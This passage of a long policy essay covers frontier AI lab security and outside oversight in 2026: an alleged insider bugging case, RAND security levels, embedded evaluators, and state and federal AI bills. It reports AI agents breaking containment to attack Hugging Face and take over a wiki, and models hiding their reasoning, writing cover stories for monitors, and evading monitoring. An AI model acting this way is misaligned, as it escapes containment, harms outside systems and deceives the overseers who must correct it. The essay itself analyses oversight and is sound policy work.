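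Prosecutors at first emphasized his foreign ties. A member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture, and he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers answered that he was applying for US citizenship and had a naturalization interview in November. A judge refused bail on October 19 because he might flee.

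By late November, prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge released him on a $1 million bond on November 24. But a prosecutor said that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Engineers handle trade secrets in their work, so having this material does not show that he stole it. The defense calls him an overly curious tinkerer.

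If a court accepts the prosecution's account, Alfozan's motive could be personal ambition, foreign recruitment or both. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. He faces up to five years in prison. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

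### Stopping an attacker who has a badge

The allegations are a useful test of RAND's scheme because the attacker they describe did not need to break into the building or steal a password. The table applies RAND's measures to that attacker. RAND wrote several of these measures for rooms that hold model weights, and the table extends them to a conference room.

| Level | Relevant measures | Likely effect |
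|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access limited to what each job requires, activity logs | An internal tool could refuse questions about executives' meetings, and logs would help investigators |
| SL2 | Office security, visitor controls | Little, because the attacker is an employee |
| SL3 | Routine sweeps for devices, insider-threat program | Staff could find the recorder or notice suspicious questions |
| SL4 | Ban on unauthorized devices, integrity tests | Guards could stop the recorder at the door |
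| SL5 | Supervised access, rigorous device inspections | Nobody would be alone in the room long enough to hide it |

RAND says SL2 does not cover insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is therefore the first level intended to stop someone like the alleged attacker.

OpenAI was apparently already using one SL3 measure, sweeping for recording devices. The Financial Times, relayed by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, reports that staff found the device during a routine check, which investigators say took place about two days after it was installed. But prosecutors say that Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings and had captured dozens of meetings during three weeks of September. A recorder in place for two days could have produced at most about 48 hours. If both claims are correct, earlier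 recording went undetected, and a sweep every few weeks would not have been enough.

Cheaper precautions might also have helped. The room had no camera when the recorder was installed, and the complaint does not explain how an employee without permission got in. A lock that opened only for approved badges and sent an alert after repeated attempts would have cost much less than most of RAND's higher-level measures.

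None of this would protect the weights from an employee whose job requires using them. To guard against theft by such employees, RAND recommends software that lets researchers run a model without copying its weights, and approval by more than one person for sensitive actions. A dishonest engineer would then need an accomplice or a flaw in the software to steal the weights. Even with either of these, hardware limits at SL4 would slow the transfer.

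### The costs of tighter security

Such restrictions slow research. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a laboratory could not secure them without cutting that number to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some thought would barely affect legitimate users and others considered both harmful and ineffective.

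A laboratory that is alone in accepting these delays may fall behind its rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described this pressure when he wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", though he did not claim that speed was worth the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic also have commercial reasons to keep a fairly open research culture, which helps them recruit and lets ideas spread between teams.

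RAND replies that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict between useful access and safe storage by letting researchers run experiments through software that cannot copy the weights. RAND's experts also overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a computer processes it, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. These measures will help less with work that requires changing the weights or inspecting the model's internal computations.

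Tighter security can also lead a laboratory to suspect people because of their nationality. Ding is Chinese, and Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so an anxious company might avoid hiring from either country. If a laboratory had 200 employees from countries that worried its security staff, and two of them were spies, dismissing the whole group would remove 198 innocent people along with the spies. It would not stop an American from selling secrets for money, and it would make other employees less willing to report a foreign government's attempt to recruit them.

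Foreign governments may nevertheless find it easier to pressure people with family or business interests in their territory. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case pointed to two former Twitter employees, one convicted of spying for Saudi officials and the other accused of it. Laboratories could address this risk more fairly by asking everyone with sensitive access about foreign contacts and outside businesses, and by restricting what any one person can take. These rules would have covered Ding's alleged startup without treating all Chinese engineers as suspects.

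Secrecy harms safety most by leaving fewer colleagues able to notice a problem. The five people who criticized OpenAI's repository objected to broad access, but such access also lets an engineer see that another team has skipped a test. OpenAI already failed to pass warnings to the right people before the Hugging Face breach, and stricter separation between teams could make such failures more common.

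An insider-threat program could discourage warnings too. Software that flags employees for opening many unfamiliar documents may not distinguish a spy from someone collecting evidence of a dangerous practice. A company could also use security as an excuse to punish that person, and outsiders would struggle to judge its explanation if the documents were secret.

The company can avoid much of this conflict by restricting access to weights more tightly than access to safety records. Very few people need to be able to copy a model, but many can safely read its test results, incident reports and lists of unresolved problems. The company would still have to restrict some records, such as those describing how to make a pathogen or exploit an unrepaired flaw. It could share these with an embedded evaluator and a few safety staff from different teams, and let them report concerns without going through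 the project's managers.

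## Outside oversight, as proposed and as it exists

Most outsiders who examine frontier laboratories do so by invitation. An embedded evaluator may read incident reports that few employees see, but cannot make the company act on them. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed or adopted other forms of oversight, which differ mainly in who can start them and how easily a company can avoid them.

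### From published policies to stop orders

A safety framework takes effect when the company's own tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal group assesses the safeguards, but management makes the final decision. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise.

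In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said the weakness of such policies is that, without hard constraints, a company can easily persuade itself to cut its testing short to keep up with competitors.

Anthropic's framework used to contain something close to a hard constraint. In October 2024 the company said it would delay a model that came close to certain dangerous capabilities until it could contain the risk. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one laboratory may achieve little if an equally capable and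 less careful rival carries on. But the change removes the pledge in close races, where it would matter most because companies are then most tempted to skimp on safety.

A company can report an incident only if someone there notices it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it to California would probably have depended on that exception.

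In *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore calls for companies to report serious incidents during internal training and testing too, and to preserve the logs. His proposal would cover a breach like OpenAI's, though companies could report only the incidents they detected.

An independent auditor can find problems the company has missed if there is enough time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biology capabilities before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,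 told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Government testers also work by agreement, but they can be very effective. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the American testing center found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center's staff at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The staff had early access but kept testing after the release, which is a good reason not to end an evaluation at release.

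Testing can also cause accidents. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two of its outside partners. Any law that requires more testing should therefore set containment rules for the testers too.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model. Under a stop order, the developer can carry on until an official shows that the model is dangerous. A licensing agency may rely on outdated thresholds or grow too close to the firms it licenses. The usual risk with a stop order is that the evidence comes after the harm.

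The US government has already halted access to AI models without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

### What became of the 2024 proposals

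Gladstone's 2024 plan would have given most of these powers to a federal agency. The table compares its main proposals with what was in place in December 2026.

| Proposal in 2024 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal agency to license advanced models | None. The June 2026 executive order expressly creates no license |
| Civil and criminal liability for developers | No federal law specific to frontier models. California can fine companies that violate SB 53, and ordinary state injury law still applies |
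| Incident warning system | Partial. State law requires some reports, and the federal task force plans a reporting system |
| Supply-chain controls | Partial. Export controls cover advanced chips, but there is no general licensing of chips or data centers |
| International agency to check compliance | None. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents |

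Proposals to collect information have done better than proposals to restrict development, partly because a careful company loses little by reporting an accident but could lose a product if a regulator refuses it a license.

### State and European rules

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to send the state risk summaries that cover internal use of their models, including models never released to the public, but the companies write these summaries themselves.

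New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final form resembles SB 53, but it requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defense against some injury lawsuits. The defense would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so much would depend on how strictly the attorney general supervised these organizations.

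Since August 2026, the European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models than any American state, because it can order a company to withdraw a model. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. But NPR notes that the EU recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. The AI Act also mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it is poorly suited to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

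Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override the state laws. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked 2025 text that dismissed SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the president signed an order in December 2025 telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money as part of a campaign against state AI laws, but the campaign later stalled in court. In March 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* predicted that the administration would target California's and New York's frontier laws first.

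In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill to regulate AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the draft would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but not from regulating activities after deployment. A month after the draft's release, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The attack happened before deployment, the stage at which the draft would have barred state regulation. Dividing state authority this way may have looked more sensible when most people worried about chatbots.

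### Federal arrangements

In the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, six companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. These commitments are voluntary. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

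The other federal arrangements also rely more on requests than on requirements. The pre-release screening that involves the National Security Agency is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities. The new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could improve oversight significantly if its planned reporting system covers internal tests and the companies use it.

The United States also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on September 25, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not let either country inspect the other's laboratories, a power Gladstone's international agency would have needed.

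### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

Earlier outside evaluators mainly tested the model itself. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave testers early and near-final versions of o3, a 2025 model. An embedded evaluator should also see how the company trained the model, which alarms went off and what the staff did about them.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed putting such evaluators inside the laboratories. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

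Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. A group of evaluators responded with an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. The objection is reasonable even if Accenture's staff are honest, because a damaging report could cost their employer sales.

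Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses much of this criticism. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

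METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it is confidential. METR has used a similar right before, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

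Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and in October only METR was in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish freely. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company, since large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR's recourse is to publish a complaint.

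### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. They can also talk to some of the researchers responsible. The table draws on ITPro and on Mowshowitz, who quotes the companies' announcements at length.

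| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
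| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing the computations inside models | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

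This last rule has the fair aim of protecting OpenAI from rumor. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, and no document records it. If OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm some information and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the agreements with the standard METR published in October, which said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to and in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams.

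Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays an NPR report, adds that assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work informally. Assessors may have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list, and must involve management before talking to anyone else.

OpenAI responds in the same account that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations, and says it expects these relationships to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the accord calls for an independent evaluator but not for employee-like access.

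Altman publicly promised outside oversight that the November agreements do not provide. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are useful but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

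The Hugging Face breach shows how limits on whom assessors can talk to could keep them from learning about a problem. A team noticed the agents' activity in late May, but leaders missed its significance. An assessor who could read Slack and talk to anyone might have found that team, but probably not if those leaders had chosen everyone the assessor met.

### The evaluators' own weaknesses

An evaluator can have good access and still be too close to the company. METR takes no payment from laboratories, but it said in one report that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models encourage a "cordial relationship". It shares a research center with some laboratory staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's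 links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

Goodfire may also have a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

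Better funding alone won't solve this. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the organization has struggled to hire enough researchers. The field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide. Many people with the right skills have worked at a laboratory or have friends at one, so excluding them all would leave too few evaluators.

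A laboratory that gives embedded evaluators an employee's access also gives thieves another target, so it has to trust the evaluators' security as well as their judgment. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Even short assignments have produced useful findings. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack is more useful to the public when outsiders have tried to defeat that monitoring.

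### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarizes its main provisions. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the developers, who could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

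An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The department could not then stop the model itself. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes what would have to happen next:

1. The commerce secretary would personally approve a detailed case explaining how the model could cause catastrophic harm, and when.
2. The government would take that case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
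3. It would have to show that the danger was imminent and that no less restrictive measure would work.
4. The judge would decide the matter afresh, without deferring to the department's expertise.
5. Any order would expire after 45 days, and to renew it the government would have to prove the whole case again.

The harm would have to meet California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

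The 45-day limit matters a great deal if a problem takes a long time to fix. To stop a model for a full year, the government would need nine orders in a row. If it had a 90% chance of winning each one and the decisions were independent, it would have only a 39% chance of winning all nine. The true figure should be higher, because a judge who had accepted the evidence once would probably accept it again. But the company would still have nine chances to get the model back, and officials would have to keep preparing the same case.

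The imminence test may be the more serious obstacle. A model that was about to help someone kill 51 people this week would meet the test. Wiblin doubts whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would meet it, because the draft refers to a "present or impending" danger. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A government facing a possible loss of control would often be confident that the danger was unacceptable but unable to say when it would arrive.

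### What the states would lose

The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiblin says this would undo most of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Another clause lists states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but nothing in the leaked text connects this clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep that power. Wiblin thinks the omission was a mistake, since the clause has no obvious purpose otherwise.

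Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Congress completed and passed the proposal, reserving such orders for the commerce secretary, the law could end that part of the states' pending case.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from people who had read the draft bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does, because it replaces state powers with a federal one that officials could hardly ever use. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, notes that in June Anthropic said Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.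 He considers the bill weaker than that framework.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI is more favorable, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other laboratories have. He also finds its rules on auditors' access to information better than those in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. But he says the FRONTIER Act gives the government much more power to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency.

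### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft was a starting point for discussion and did not contain everything the company wants. Anthropic believes federal law should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. The draft leaves states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserves liability under state common law. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut a model down.

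This is consistent with what Amodei said in 2025, when he opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes his warning that a ban without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The draft does offer a national policy, so the disagreement is about whether that policy is strong enough to justify what the states would give up. It is unclear whether Cimino's promised changes would let a state halt a model.

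Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compares the procedure for stop orders to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answers that in a workplace emergency the government can obtain a temporary order before the company receives notice, and that AI may cause irreversible harm. The comparison therefore supports a court's involvement, but not the long list of things the government must prove before it can halt a model.

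Cimino makes a better case on internal models. The draft would let a court halt a laboratory's own use of a dangerous model, and it would require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Mowshowitz welcomes the first provision as a big improvement but complains that the Hugging Face breach would have triggered nothing because it fell below the casualty and damage thresholds. He seems right that a court could not have ordered a halt, but by Cimino's description, OpenAI would have had to report the breach.

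### Objections to stronger oversight

Some opponents see safety rules as a way for large companies to hold back small ones. The leaked 2025 draft order attributed state AI laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". That criticism fits SB 53 poorly, since the law's heaviest duties apply only to large developers. It is more convincing for audits, because a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace a strict one. Bullock thinks the government must at least license auditors to stop them from competing to be lenient, but Anthropic's draft would only register them. Cimino says the company is still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

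Others fear that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. Technology groups complain about the burden of following different rules in each state. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that new regulation is unnecessary because a company whose model caused damage would face enormous civil and criminal liability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe. Liability encourages care, but it works poorly for a disaster whose damage exceeds what the company could pay, and it does nothing about near misses. Huang also assumes that somebody would have the evidence and the power to close the laboratories.

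Transformer's *A deal not worth making* proposed a compromise in 2025 to address the complaint about differing state rules. Congress would require transparency and perhaps testing from frontier developers, and would override state law only on those subjects. Anthropic's draft resembles this compromise, and the reaction to the draft shows how much it matters whether such a deal includes a power to stop development.

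The fear of abuse by the executive is harder to dismiss. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, four months before it forced the June suspension. If stop orders were easy to issue, a president could use them to extract political favors from one company while ignoring dangerous work at a friendlier one. Wiblin wants much stronger rules than Anthropic does, but says he understands why it would not want to give this government wide discretion.

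Two proposals would limit that abuse without making the power nearly useless. Mowshowitz would let the government halt a model first and let the company quickly challenge the order in court, so a bad order would not last long. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that one hostile or indifferent commerce secretary would not decide everything. Under either proposal, the judge would still need evidence from inside the laboratory, which would usually have to come from an evaluator the laboratory had chosen or an employee willing to speak.

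## What employees have warned about

Laboratory employees have described what they see at work in anonymous interviews, resignation posts, essays and open letters. They allege that safety work gets too little time and staff, that companies fail to contain or monitor their models, and that some laboratories manipulate tests. They also complain about executives' incentives and the overall pace of AI development. An investigator could use emails and logs to check a claim about monitoring, but could not check a forecast of disaster that way.

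### Too little time and staff for safety

Some of the earliest complaints reached the public through the Gladstone report, which quoted laboratory employees without naming them or their companies. According to Perrigo (2024) in TIME, one employee worried about what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety", and thought it came from a desire not to slow down work on more powerful systems. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's requests for comment.

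Jan Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who left just before him, had led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, who said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

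Staff records could confirm Kokotajlo's figure, but they would not show whether Leike's complaint is justified, because a company can move safety work to other teams. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at large technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety team, dissolve it in a reorganization and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. To assess that complaint, an outsider would need to know how much time and computing power the new teams spend on the old team's problems.

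An article in Lawfare argued that resignations like Leike's and Kokotajlo's are themselves evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. OpenAI was arguably the best place to work on the danger, so people who took the danger seriously would otherwise have stayed. This argument is weaker for someone who can do the same work elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic, so his departure may show little more than that he preferred another laboratory.

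The most detailed complaint about rushed launches came from David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected especially to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

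Robinson wants laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). The Hugging Face breach supports his view, since the test continued in June after on-call staff misjudged an alert. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for change but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

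### Containment and monitoring

Another of Gladstone's sources said in 2024 that their laboratory expected to build an AGI soon but could not adequately contain one. Others feared that a sophisticated attacker could steal the models. Leopold Aschenbrenner and other OpenAI employees raised related concerns after the 2023 breach of the company's messaging system, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

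Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two of the company's employees gave the most important warning about monitoring. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman revealed the warning on September 29, 2026, in The New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

The two employees had emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests meant to gauge how sophisticated the models were and to secure them. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that the company then added no security protocols. They were not authorized to speak publicly, and the newspaper did not name them or the executives who answered.

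In the full article, which DT Next carried, two employees said that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, including the lack of monitoring, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly each time. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Sam Altman was not closely involved.

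OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it recognized "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. The newspaper does not quote him as confirming or denying the exchange with the two employees. Twenty House Democrats later complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Congress (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

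This evidence is stronger than most anonymous testimony because the reporters saw the employees' messages, so the employees could not have invented their concern after the breach. It is less clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' answer in writing or heard about it from the employees. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, so it helps that much of the support for the warning comes from OpenAI itself.

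OpenAI said in its August report on the breach that the models in its cyber tests lacked systems that automatically review and block risky activity, according to Metz and Stone. The two employees were therefore right that monitoring during tests was poor.

However, they may have been writing about other tests. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the attack, whereas the executives were reportedly worried about a release date. We also don't know how many other employees warned of problems that never occurred. In a company with thousands of staff, somebody will probably have warned about almost any failure, and reporters have good reason to look for the warnings that preceded a disaster. Still, the executives' reported answer is troubling however many false alarms they had received, because it addressed the schedule and not whether the monitoring was adequate.

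Outside security researchers described a similar reception. When the firm Hacktron showed OpenAI how it had broken into the company's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation said that his team's report of a serious flaw was neglected until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. These researchers had their own reasons to publicize their findings, but they did not share the employees' grievances or depend on OpenAI for a salary.

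Anonymous employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks about a swarm of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident and confirmed it only after Reuters reported the story, Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune.

### The November 2026 report on unreleased models

By November, some employees worried that their companies could not control their newest models at all. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

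The sources told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. In the quoted replies, neither company disputed what the sources said about the models.

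The claim about hidden reasoning has some independent support. OpenAI had already published tests in which GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors when told to. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in October, wrote more generally in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading". Korbak was describing his own research, since he had worked on finding the cause of the decline in Astra-class models.

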